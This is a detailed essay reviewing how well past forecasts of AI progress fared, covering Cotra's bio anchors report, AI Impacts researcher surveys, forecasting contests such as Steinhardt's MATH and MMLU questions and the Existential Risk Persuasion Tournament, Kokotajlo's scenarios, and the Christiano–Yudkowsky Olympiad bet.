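Some critics think Alexander is too lenient with the report. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute required was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a more specific objection from David Schneider-Joseph to Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. Cotra based this estimate partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objects that those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they could hardly measure how efficient algorithms were in 2020.

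This is a good criticism of the method, although a 300-fold error would move the date by only four or five years at Cotra's growth rate. In response to the broader charge, Alexander says that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out and that the most plausible one alone gives almost the same date. He concedes that this may have been luck. No one can check the requirement until people agree that some system is transformative.

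In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that social pressure had largely fixed the forecast date in advance, and that if the estimated rate of algorithmic progress had been faster, Cotra would have changed something else to keep the date reasonable. Alexander answered that Cotra had little room to choose, because only one suitable study existed. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so the model left room for judgement. The date therefore depended on judgement more than is apparent from the arithmetic, though this doesn't show that Cotra misused the model.

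The report's stated uncertainty was also too narrow. According to Alexander, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, traced this to the model's use of single values for growth rates that should have been ranges.

### What people could learn from compute

The growth in computing power was a good reason to expect large changes in AI. OpenAI warned in 2018 that continued growth in compute could bring rapid gains in ability, and Cotra correctly assumed in her model that much larger training runs would keep producing better systems. Someone who took either the warning or the model seriously would have been better prepared for the 2020s than someone who expected AI to keep improving one narrow product at a time.

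The same data also supported a pessimistic forecast. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought. Progress should therefore slow once the spending became unaffordable. This was a reasonable inference from the systems of the time, but it failed because the next large gain came from a different kind of system that needed barely more compute than the previous record.

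Yudkowsky objected that some new method would probably make the calculations in Cotra's report irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened, and treats reasoning models as a change in the slope of the existing trend. His view is fair as a judgement on the date, but reasoning models also gained ability from computation used while answering, which a forecast of training compute doesn't include.

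Cotra's model also had only one endpoint. It could give a probability that developers would reach it by 2030 or 2050, but it couldn't represent the systems that would come first. A reader in 2020 couldn't have used it to predict that language models would write software well before they could reliably use a web browser.

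## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Unlike Cotra's model, a survey can cover as many steps toward advanced AI as its designers can think of. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Baobao Zhang led a similar one in 2019. The 2016 survey closed in June, almost four years before GPT-3, so it records what researchers expected when the leading systems still had to be retrained for each task.

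### Who answered and what they were asked

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 to take the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did the same with the 2018 conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and also recontacted the people who had answered the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Participants in the 2023 survey were paid $50 and drawn from six publication venues. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

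| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines beat people at every task | Even chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 524, of whom 296 gave usable forecasts | 20% | 2060, for over 90% of tasks | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Each researcher saw four, chosen at random. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to try.

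Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

### How wording changed the answers

The two versions ask for the same information, but they produced different forecasts. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found that researchers who named dates thought AI had at least an even chance of doing 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years. Researchers who gave probabilities thought so for only 16. In 2023 the same difference in wording moved the date for every task from 17 years away to 34.

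The gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs is even harder to explain. A machine that is better and cheaper than people at every task should also be able to do every job, but in 2016 the average forecast was 45 years for tasks and 122 for jobs. The job question came after questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think of harder cases. Whatever the reason, many probably had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot.

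The forecasts also depend on how the answers are averaged. From the same 2016 answers, Grace's team calculated a 50% chance that AI would master every Atari game by about 2025, while Zhang's team, using a different average, got late 2033.

These effects weaken the survey's most famous success. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander was amazed that a panel of 352 experts had predicted in 2016 that AI would write good school history essays in 2023. But only 42 of the 352 saw that question, and about half of those saw the version that produced the date of 2023. The rest of the 42 gave a median chance of 25% by 2026. Combining the two groups gives a date of about 2026, which is still a respectable forecast.

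### Levermore's scorecard

Levermore (2023) checked which of the 32 tasks AI had achieved by February 2023. The researchers' forecasts implied about nine, and Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Making every forecast 50% slower worsened the score to about 0.27, and making every forecast faster by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. So the researchers weren't obviously too optimistic or too pessimistic about the overall pace.

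The researchers were much less accurate about which tasks would come first. They had given eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved by then, and four were: sorting unfamiliar images into classes, learning to sort long lists of numbers, answering simple factual questions and winning at poker. The four that were not achieved were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry, all games or robotics. Of the 24 tasks they had rated less likely, six were achieved. Four of those six involved writing text or code, such as simple Python programs and answers to open-ended questions. Progress was faster than expected on language and slower on games and robotics, so the errors largely cancelled out in the total number of tasks achieved.

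The researchers gained little from telling the tasks apart. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 should come true, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The researchers did know something about the order, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. But their confident mistakes about games and laundry cancelled nearly everything they gained elsewhere.

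Levermore's scoring was also crude, because it rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards. Drawing straight lines between the dates instead gives a score of 0.22. Shifting the forecasts then carries a smaller penalty, with scores of 0.23 for slower forecasts and 0.25 for faster ones. These results still support the conclusion about the overall pace, but less strongly.

### Disputed verdicts

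Several verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the question:

- **School essays.** Levermore marked this as not yet achieved, while Alexander marked it as achieved in 2023. The essay had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 those were programs that looked for copied text, and ChatGPT's essays were mostly original in that sense. Alexander's verdict seems better.
- **Explaining game play.** Both marked this as achieved. But the task was to explain a machine's moves in any game that machines play well. ChatGPT could write a plausible explanation in early 2023, but it had no access to what a Go or StarCraft program had calculated. The explanation only had to feel complete to a layman, which helps the case for a yes, but a no seems more reasonable for that date.
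- **All Atari games.** Levermore and Alexander marked this as not achieved. Zhang and colleagues counted it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores. Those scores cover 57 games, and the question said "all Atari games", but most researchers would probably have had the standard set in mind.

Changing all three verdicts gives 11 successes and a Brier score of 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 from giving every task a 28% chance. Changing one verdict from no to yes on a task rated at 10% adds 0.025, so the score is too sensitive to a few judgements to support fine comparisons. Zhang and colleagues counted only two milestones, Atari and poker, as achieved by January 2022. Alexander dated four to 2021 or earlier, and only poker is on both lists.

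### The same forecasts in late 2026

The verdicts in this table are new, and neither Levermore nor AI Impacts has endorsed them. The dates are the median answers from the 2016 respondents who were asked to name years.

| Task | Even chance by | Judgement for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II against the best players, from video of the screen | 2021 | Not shown. AlphaStar didn't rank above the very best players or learn from video |
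| High-grade school history essay | 2023 | Achieved by early 2023 |
| All Atari games | 2026 | Achieved in 2020 on the standard set |
| Explaining a machine's moves in any game | 2026 | Probably achieved. An agent can run the game program, test other moves and describe the results |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | Achieved, since AI has solved much harder problems |
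| Routinely finding and proving theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Largely achieved. AI has proved many such theorems, but it is less clear how often it chooses them |

The table omits physical tasks such as folding laundry, because success at them depends on speed in ordinary conditions, which demonstrations seldom measure. The 2023 survey added two tasks, building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model, and respondents thought AI had at least an even chance of being able to do each by 2028. Agents that can handle 16-hour software tasks can very likely do both.

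The mathematics forecasts were wrong by about 25 and 40 years. Yet they were among the best in Levermore's scoring, because researchers had rated both tasks as unlikely by 2023 and neither had happened by then. Scoring long-range forecasts early favours people who gave late dates, because a date can't be shown to be too late until the event happens. Levermore also warned that accuracy on near-term tasks might not carry over to distant ones.

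### Why the survey missed the change in generality

The researchers gave a separate date for each task, and nobody asked them whether one system would do several. But according to Alexander, judges ruled that ChatGPT alone had achieved five of the milestones. That is as many as all the other systems on Levermore's list combined.

To see what the answers leave out, suppose that five tasks each have a 30% chance of becoming feasible by some date. If each needs its own program and the programs succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five become feasible is

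0.3⁵ = 0.24%.

If one general system would do all five, the chance is 30%. A researcher who expected five separate programs and one who expected a single general system could give the same survey answers, and their forecasts would then receive the same Brier score whatever happened.

Two questions came closer to measuring generality. One was about when a program would play an unfamiliar computer game as well as a human novice after ten minutes' practice, and the median answer was ten years. This was a good test of transfer, but only among games. The other was about machines that are better than people at every task, a standard so demanding that a system could become much more general without meeting it. None of the questions covered the range in between, where GPT-3 and its successors turned out to be.

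### How the dates moved

The later surveys are better evidence of whether researchers saw the transition coming. Between 2016 and 2022, which included the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. In the next fourteen months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. If researchers had widely expected a system like ChatGPT in 2022, its arrival would have given them little reason to change their forecasts so much.

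Neither the mix of respondents nor the question wording explains the shift. Grace and colleagues included researchers from four more publication venues in 2023, but those from the original two gave almost the same dates as the others. The wording was the same in both years. The average date for the 32 individual tasks moved much less, by one year, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their general outlook more than their views of particular problems.

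The 2019 survey, conducted seven months after GPT-2, shows a similar pattern. Researchers gave about the same date for nearly every task as in 2016. The 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues could match to their 2016 answers moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, though the change could be due to chance in so small a group. But researchers did notice progress in language. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, whereas the 2016 survey had put it at 2059, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformers were the reason.

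In 2022, some researchers didn't recognise what AI could already do. The survey still asked about poker, which a program had mastered in 2019, and the median forecast was 2027. Such questions may have confused people, who could reasonably assume that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. Alexander therefore looked at the five milestones that ChatGPT achieved about four months after the survey closed. Researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years. By the survey's definition of feasible, the right answer was arguably zero years, because OpenAI had already trained the underlying model.

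Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds suitable for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the current date. If so, forecast dates should slip by a year each year. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical date for a task slipped by three years, half as much as this habit alone would produce. This is only suggestive, since dates also slip for good reasons when progress is slower than expected, as it was in games. But the habit would explain how respondents could forecast well in 2016 and badly in 2022 using similar methods.

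### The mathematics forecast of December 2024

Todd reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a major open mathematics problem until about 2054. AI did so less than two years later. The 2023 version of the question required the system to solve one problem from a list, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. A strict judge might therefore reject a proof that a mathematician had helped to guide, but that would do little to defend a forecast that was about 28 years too late.

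Researchers had done better on contest mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to reach the Putnam milestone in 2051. By 2022 they had moved that date to 2027, which was close to correct. But they wrongly expected a long wait between AI solving hard problems with known answers and solving open ones. In 2023 they also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem.

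Benchmark trends gave no better date, but a forecast of 2054 suggests confidence that a solution was far off. The evidence available in December 2024 justified only uncertainty about when the problem would be solved.

### Criticisms and Grace's replies

Critics have questioned whether the people who answered were typical. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey with so many invitations, and that the invitations didn't mention risk. A similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. The organisers gave most questions to only a random subset of people, which critics mistook for many people skipping questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

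These replies are convincing, but much of Grace's defence concerns the survey's estimates of extinction risk, and representativeness could matter differently for forecasts of progress. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and by 2023 the companies knew most about the next models. There is no direct evidence, though, that industry researchers would have given better answers. In 2016, at least, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when a researcher expected machines to be able to do every task. The region where researchers had been undergraduates mattered far more. Those who had studied in Asia expected it to take 30 years on average, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America.

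Another suspicion is that the organisers, whose funders worry about AI risk, might have wanted alarming answers. Grace says that funding was easy to find and that much of it went on paying respondents, to make the sample more representative. The results are also reassuring, because a survey designed to make advanced AI seem close would be unlikely to produce dates around 2060.

Grace argues that such guesses are worth collecting because policy always depends on guesses about the future, and those of a large, informed group are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. But Grace also lists the inconsistency of the answers as a serious weakness and advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the full range of individual answers and combining the questions about tasks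 and jobs. Both changes would make the uncertainty more obvious, since a headline date of 2047 leaves out the disagreement between researchers and the date of 2116 that others gave to nearly the same question.

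## Forecasting contests and published predictions, 2021 to 2026

Forecasting contests avoid some of the problems of surveys. Each question has a deadline and rules for settling it, and the organisers usually reward accuracy, which gives people a reason to research their answers. Several contests and a few published predictions from 2021 onward covered the period when language models became reasoning models and agents.

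### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had released the MATH benchmark that year, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Two of the benchmarks tested language models: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, the four-option test covering 57 subjects.

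The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the benchmark, had said that making models larger would not alone be a practical way to solve it if existing trends continued. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, close to the forecast for 2025.

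On MMLU, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. This result and the one on MATH were both in the far tails of their probability distributions. Their forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks. Scores rose slightly faster than predicted on recognising actions in videos, and slightly slower on classifying images altered to fool the network.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but this doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, thought there was a 90% chance that the result would have been above the 95th percentile of his forecast even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit. The June 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

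The record came from Minerva, which Google built on PaLM, a model that scored only about 9% on MATH. Google trained PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its reasoning and took the most common answer from many attempts. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" was therefore largely right that size alone wouldn't be enough, but the other methods needed few resources and arrived within a year. Researchers published the most important results on written-out reasoning and voting after the contest had closed, so the forecasters couldn't have used them.

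Google published Minerva on the day of the deadline. If it had waited one more day, the record on MATH would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the forecasters could have known that scores on a new benchmark sometimes jump. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A much wider distribution for MATH would have been reasonable, even with the same median.

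### Better forecasts a year later

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score at that date was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter predictions, was similar but slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was at one point 72.5%, although combining the answers of two existing models would already have given about 74%.

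For MATH, Steinhardt listed specific ways to improve on Minerva, such as a larger model, more mathematical text and better written reasoning, and estimated how many points each might add. He found it easy to imagine a total of 14 points, and the actual gain was 19. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text. He had also not considered that the next record-holder might have less mathematical training than Minerva, as it did. These two oversights pushed the forecast in opposite directions. (The 78% that OpenAI reached with its step-by-step verifier didn't count, because the training data broke the contest's rules.)

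The second round was much easier because Minerva's release had already revealed the combination of methods that nobody had foreseen. Forecasters now had to judge only how much further those methods could raise scores. They also didn't assume that scores would rise by more than 40 points again the next year. Their success was limited to two questions over one year.

Metaculus has a weaker record on a larger set of questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 settled questions from a tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their average score was 0.70, compared with the site's average of 2.17 for comparable questions. Spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would score zero. Some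 questions may have had little to do with AI progress. For instance, one measure of computing power covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Prieto found no bias in an earlier series of 34 questions answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts, but that was too few to check benchmarks separately.

### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a direct comparison between people who know the subject and people who are good at forecasting. It brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy, and had them try to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

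| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they also underestimated the results. The four results aren't independent evidence, because general improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

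Some of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%. They seem not to have taken into account that Minerva had just reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage, around October. By then, at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

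Optimism about technology could explain some of it too. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and this made their forecasts on those topics less accurate. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

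Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well such a rule would have predicted AI benchmarks.

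### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers to forecast the end of 2025. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
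|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches a human expert's solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
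| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These are good forecasts, especially for people who already expected rapid progress and might have been tempted to exaggerate it. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, and the average was 81%. Most respondents didn't give a range, though, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

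The near-perfect median for FrontierMath overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because it combined errors in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the median was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

Some people forecasting Cybench scores reasoned that the tasks sounded hard, instead of extrapolating from the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

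The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because it started from an outdated figure. The companies' revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

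### Forecasts for 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In its first rounds, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

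The panel also underestimated progress over much shorter periods. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The section had only 15 problems, so solving a few more raised the score sharply. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The forecast was still clearly too low, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

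In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon for an 80% chance of success, which is shorter than the more familiar 50% horizon. The 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports.

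A simple calculation suggests what went wrong. There were 8.4 months left in the year, so with a doubling time of d months, the forecast is

1.5 × 2^(8.4/d) hours.

Doubling every seven months, the rate in METR's first paper, gives 3.4 hours, which matches the experts' median. Doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. The experts may not have done this calculation, but their answers fit the slower trend, even though progress had sped up about two years earlier.

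Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored these and other forecasts in October 2026. His prediction of a six-hour time horizon looked about right, but he did much worse on mathematics. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of the Millennium Prize kind by the end of 2027. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

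Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and that experts did somewhat better. Todd also judges that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That judgement depends on which of their statements one counts. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any individual person's intelligence by the end of 2025.

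### Which line to extend

Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. This was sensible given the uncertainty, but the faster rate continued. The speedup can't explain all the errors in these contests, because forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2022.

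The other mistake was to think of progress in percentage points. Todd now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as similar in size to a rise from 10% to 20%. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p, express the same idea and also allow for the slowdown near 100%:

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
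| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

The S-shaped curves fitted earlier to FrontierMath assume that log-odds rise steadily. Comparing them with straight lines, and adding MATH, gives mixed results:

| Scores used | Forecast date | Straight line | Log-odds | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: 6.9% in mid-2021, 50.3% in mid-2022 | June 2023 | 94% | 93% | 69.6% |
| FrontierMath: 2% in November 2024, 41% in December 2025 | September 2026 | about 65% | about 85% | 94% |
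| FrontierMath: 24% in December 2024, 41% in December 2025 | September 2026 | about 52% | about 55% | 94% |

Extrapolating in log-odds gave a much better forecast for FrontierMath when the series began with the very low score. It barely helped when the series began a month later, after o3, or on MATH, where both methods projected a gain like Minerva's every year. After a sudden jump, forecasters have to decide how much of it was a one-off gain, whichever scale they use. Steinhardt's list of likely improvements was more useful on MATH because it addressed that question directly.

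### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Forecasters in these contests mostly predicted how high scores on known tests would go. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, tried something closer to predicting a transition. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story of how AI might develop year by year. He went through it with an interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

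The story moves from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write "notes to self" before answering, and then to groups of models that work together and check each other. Chatbots, reasoning models and agents appeared in roughly this order. For 2025 he wrote that larger models would no longer be the exciting part, and that "What's cool is making them run longer in bureaucracies", by which he meant those groups of cooperating models. He also foresaw training runs costing over $100 million by 2023 and a dispute between the United States and China over chips, though he dated the dispute two years too late.

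He wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps with their own technology, and new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. He was also wrong about how agents would be trained. He thought developers would train language models on games such as Diplomacy, using the methods of the 2010s game-playing systems. Developers did use reinforcement learning, but on mathematics, programming and web research. He now says he should have considered the business case, because processing video is expensive and few customers would pay more for a chatbot that plays games.

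He started from existing technology, asked what the obvious next step would be, wrote that year of the story, and repeated the process from there. He projected the size of models by extending trends from work by Cotra and others. He thinks he got the years right partly by luck. Any story with this many details will be wrong somewhere. If it contained ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance of getting all ten right would be 11%. The essay was valuable because it described a plausible sequence of changes in the kind of system, which forecasters in the contests were not asked to do.

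Kokotajlo used the same method for *AI 2027*, a scenario ending in the rise of superhuman AI that he published with several co-authors in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, progress that the scenario expected in 12 months takes about 18. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Revenue, however, was ahead of schedule. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

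Two of the people who wrote the scenario did this grading, which is awkward, but the result isn't flattering enough to suggest much bias. The scenario predicted faster benchmark progress than occurred, an error few forecasters made in this period.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had argued for years about how suddenly AI would improve, looked for a question on which their predictions differed and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

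They staked credibility instead of money, in units called bits. A forecaster who gave twice as much probability to what happened gains one bit over the other:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying its model was tested in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about whether this met the exact terms, but it was at least very close.

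Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano's 8% was about the same as the experts' figure in the 2022 tournament and well above the superforecasters' 2.3%. Christiano wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question, and that others could reasonably read little into the result.

He had nevertheless seen how an AI might win early. Solving only four or five problems is sometimes enough for gold, some years' problems suit machines, and an AI would have four chances. He revised his estimate considerably after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. The 2025 contest was unusual. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The five solved problems were rated 25 or lower, and the unsolved one was rated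 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy.

According to Epoch AI, the result was more evidence of reliability than of new ability, because earlier models could already solve some problems of this difficulty. Whether a medal forecast comes true depends partly on which problems are in that year's exam. Christiano had separately estimated a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions, and neither system solved it in 2025.

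### Skill or selection?

People remember Kokotajlo's essay because much of it came true. If 100 people had published scenarios in 2021, each with a 5% chance of being about as accurate as his, there would have been a 99% chance of at least one such success. Nobody has collected the scenarios that failed, so we can't tell how much of his success was luck. The essay's detail, especially the order of the changes, counts in his favour because general enthusiasm about AI wouldn't have produced it.

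A similar problem affects any ranking of forecasters during rapid progress, because the most optimistic people will look best whether or not they know more. Questions on which optimism was a disadvantage provide a check. The tournament's experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, Kokotajlo was too optimistic about chip factories, and *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of most measured progress. Kokotajlo also says that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected human-level AI by now. These errors suggest that optimism explains some of the apparent skill.

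The AI Digest survey is a better test because 421 people answered the same questions in advance. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted the benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was also unrelated to participants' estimates of long-term risk. So far, then, short-term accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust.

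The more successful forecasters, Steinhardt, Kokotajlo and the better AI Digest respondents, started from what existing systems could do and considered what developers were likely to try next, or extended a recent trend. Several of the worst errors came from relying on how hard a task seemed, as on Cybench, or from missing a recent result, as with the superforecasters and Minerva. AI systems may also be able to forecast this way, since Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that Metaculus's professionals were ahead of the best AI forecasters by a statistically insignificant margin.

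Some people with established reputations also did well in the AI Digest survey. Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks among the top forecasters, came 14th, and Cotra came third. Cotra can be good at forecasting one year ahead even though her 2020 model predicted far too slow progress, because that model's errors in growth rates compounded over decades.

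## Leading indicators available now

By late 2026, a few companies privately held much of the information a forecaster needs about current systems and developers' plans, and AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research. Several measurements might still give warning of the next transition. The warning times below are rough judgements because none of these indicators has a track record across several transitions.

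| Indicator | Possible warning | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI | Months to a year or two | Only what companies publish |
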